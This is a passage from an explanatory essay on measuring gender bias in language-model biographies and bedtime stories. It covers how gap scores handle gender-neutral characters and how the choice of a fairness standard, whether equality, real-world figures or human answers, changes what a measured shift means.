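For example, a list with an average distance of 0.2 from the requested women's words and 0.5 from the requested men's words would score −0.3. A negative score means the list resembles what the model writes when a user asks for a woman.

In all three models, the scores for women and men differed significantly. When a model wrote about a woman without being told to, it used words similar to those it used when told to. Words about care, empathy and appearance were more often typical of women. Contrary to the stereotype, family words were more often typical of men. On average, the differences were larger in GPT-4o mini than in the older GPT-3.5, although GPT-4o mini also wrote about more women.

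A difference in wording is not always harmful. "Wife" and "husband" are gendered by definition, so Mickel and colleagues also read the words in context and grouped them by theme. Deciding which themes are harmful takes judgement, since "empathetic" is a compliment in a single biography but part of a stereotype when it appears mainly in women's biographies. All three models are now old, so the differences may be larger or smaller in current ones.

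More women in the output can mean more stereotyped portrayals. Suppose a model mentions appearance in 20% of its biographies of women. If the number of biographies of women rises from 30 to 60 per 100, the number of those that mention appearance rises from 6 to 12. If each biography is counted as entirely male or female, the gap goes from +0.40 to −0.20, which is closer to equality. Mickel and colleagues warn against simply increasing the number of women for this reason.

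*Biased Tales* found similar differences in bedtime stories. GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral wrote 5,531 stories from prompts such as "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." Other prompts used "daughter" or "child", and many also included the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion. Two people listed the main character's attributes in 1,000 stories, and GPT-4o did so for the rest.

Physical traits make up 12.7% of all attributes in the dataset, so the 55.26% rise in appearance-related attributes for girls would mean that they make up roughly 15% of a girl's attributes, compared with 10% of a boy's. "Hair", "gentle" and "loving" were among the words most associated with girls, and "adventurous", "hero" and "brave" were among those most associated with boys. A collection with as many stories about girls as about boys could have an average gap of zero and still contain all these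 differences.

Some prompts said only "child", so we can also compare portrayals with a default. Signs of wealth appeared in 3.09% of the stories for a child, 3.36% for a son and 7.75% for a daughter. Specifying a son made almost no difference, while specifying a daughter more than doubled the rate. These figures need checking against the dataset, because several groups elsewhere in the same table have identical rows, probably through a copying error.

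Counts of descriptive words do not always match how readers judge a portrayal. Muthukumarana and colleagues had three people compare 50 pairs of bedtime stories, each pair with one story for a daughter and one for a son. The readers largely agreed with each other, and their judgements of warmth matched the word counts fairly well (rank correlation 0.67). The correlations for agency (0.25) and problem-solving ability (0.04) were not clearly different from zero. A story can use many assertive words without its hero seeming assertive, or show an assertive hero through the plot alone.

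### Texts with no gendered words

Most of the talking animals in Finkley and colleagues' stories had no gender, so a gender gap that excludes them covers only a minority of the output.

An attribute can also change how often gender appears at all. In this invented example, a model writes 100 animal stories from each prompt, and every gendered story has only male or only female words:

| Prompt | No gender | Male | Female | Gap without neutral stories | Gap counting neutral stories as zero |
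|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attribute | 60 | 30 | 10 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| "Brave" | 20 | 60 | 20 | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| "Wise" | 90 | 6 | 4 | +0.20 | +0.02 |

Leaving out the neutral stories makes "brave" appear to have no effect, because there are still three male stories for every female one. But the number of male stories has doubled, and their lead over female stories has grown from 20 to 40. Counting the neutral stories as zero gives a change of +0.20, which reflects the larger lead.

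With "wise", the number of stories about female animals drops from 10 to 4, yet the stories seem fairer under both rules, with changes of −0.30 and −0.18. Neither version of the gap shows that drop, so a study with many neutral texts needs to report all three counts.

Changing the setting of the animal stories had an effect of this kind. Across the six models, 34.4% of the animals had a gender in the river stories and 47.4% in the store stories. The share of masculine animals rose from 31.6% to 45.8%, while the share of feminine ones fell from 2.8% to 1.6%. The gap between masculine and feminine grows by about 0.10 when neutral stories are excluded and by 0.15 when they count as zero, but neither figure shows that gendered animals became more common.

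Finkley and colleagues argue that developers who reduce bias by making characters neutral may erase female characters instead of representing them fairly. They suspect that such efforts explain some models' neutrality, but they did not test this. Neutral characters can also be a reasonable choice, for example when a parent wants any child to identify with the bear. The gap cannot show whether a model's neutral characters erase female ones or are a reasonable choice.

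An attribute could also remove every non-binary character from a model's stories without changing the gap. Such characters are already rare. Mickel and colleagues found none in the texts from GPT-3.5 or Llama 3.1, and GPT-4o mini's texts had none for 35 of the 63 occupations. They cite an estimate that 1.6% of the US population is non-binary. Their method identifies a character as non-binary only if the text uses an explicit term such as "non-binary", so it may miss characters referred to only as "they".

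### Choosing a standard

Subtracting a baseline postpones the choice of a standard. Suppose a model's stories about chief executives have an average gap of +0.34, and adding "caring" lowers it to +0.24. About 33% of current US chief executives are women, which corresponds to a gap of +0.34. Suppose also that people who wrote stories from the same prompt produced a gap of +0.50. The change is −0.10 in every case, but its meaning depends on the standard:

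| Standard | Target gap | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Real-world figures | +0.34 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Human answers | +0.50 | 0.16 | 0.26 |

"Caring" brings the stories closer to equality but further from both the workforce and the human answers. More data about the model would make the estimates of these distances more precise, but it could not show which distance matters for fairness.

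Whether the stories are fair is a value judgement. It depends on whether they should make women and men equally visible, show the occupation realistically, or be no more skewed than what people write.

Researchers can measure bias against one standard and judge fairness by another. Finkley and colleagues use human answers as their baseline but recommend a more equal distribution of genders than those answers had. Mickel and colleagues compare their models with both labour statistics and an even split. They object that the share of women rose even in occupations where women were already the majority, which took the models further from equality.

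One reply to these objections is that a change score is meant only to measure an attribute's effect, not to settle what is fair. People who disagree about how many girls a story collection should contain can still agree that "caring" lowered the gap by 0.2. Researchers can therefore use the score to find which words affect a model's output before anyone has agreed on a target.

The reply is sound as long as a study describes the change only as a movement toward men or women. Calling a fall in the gap "mitigation" assumes that balance is the goal, and a reader who cares more about independence could call the same fall a stereotype.
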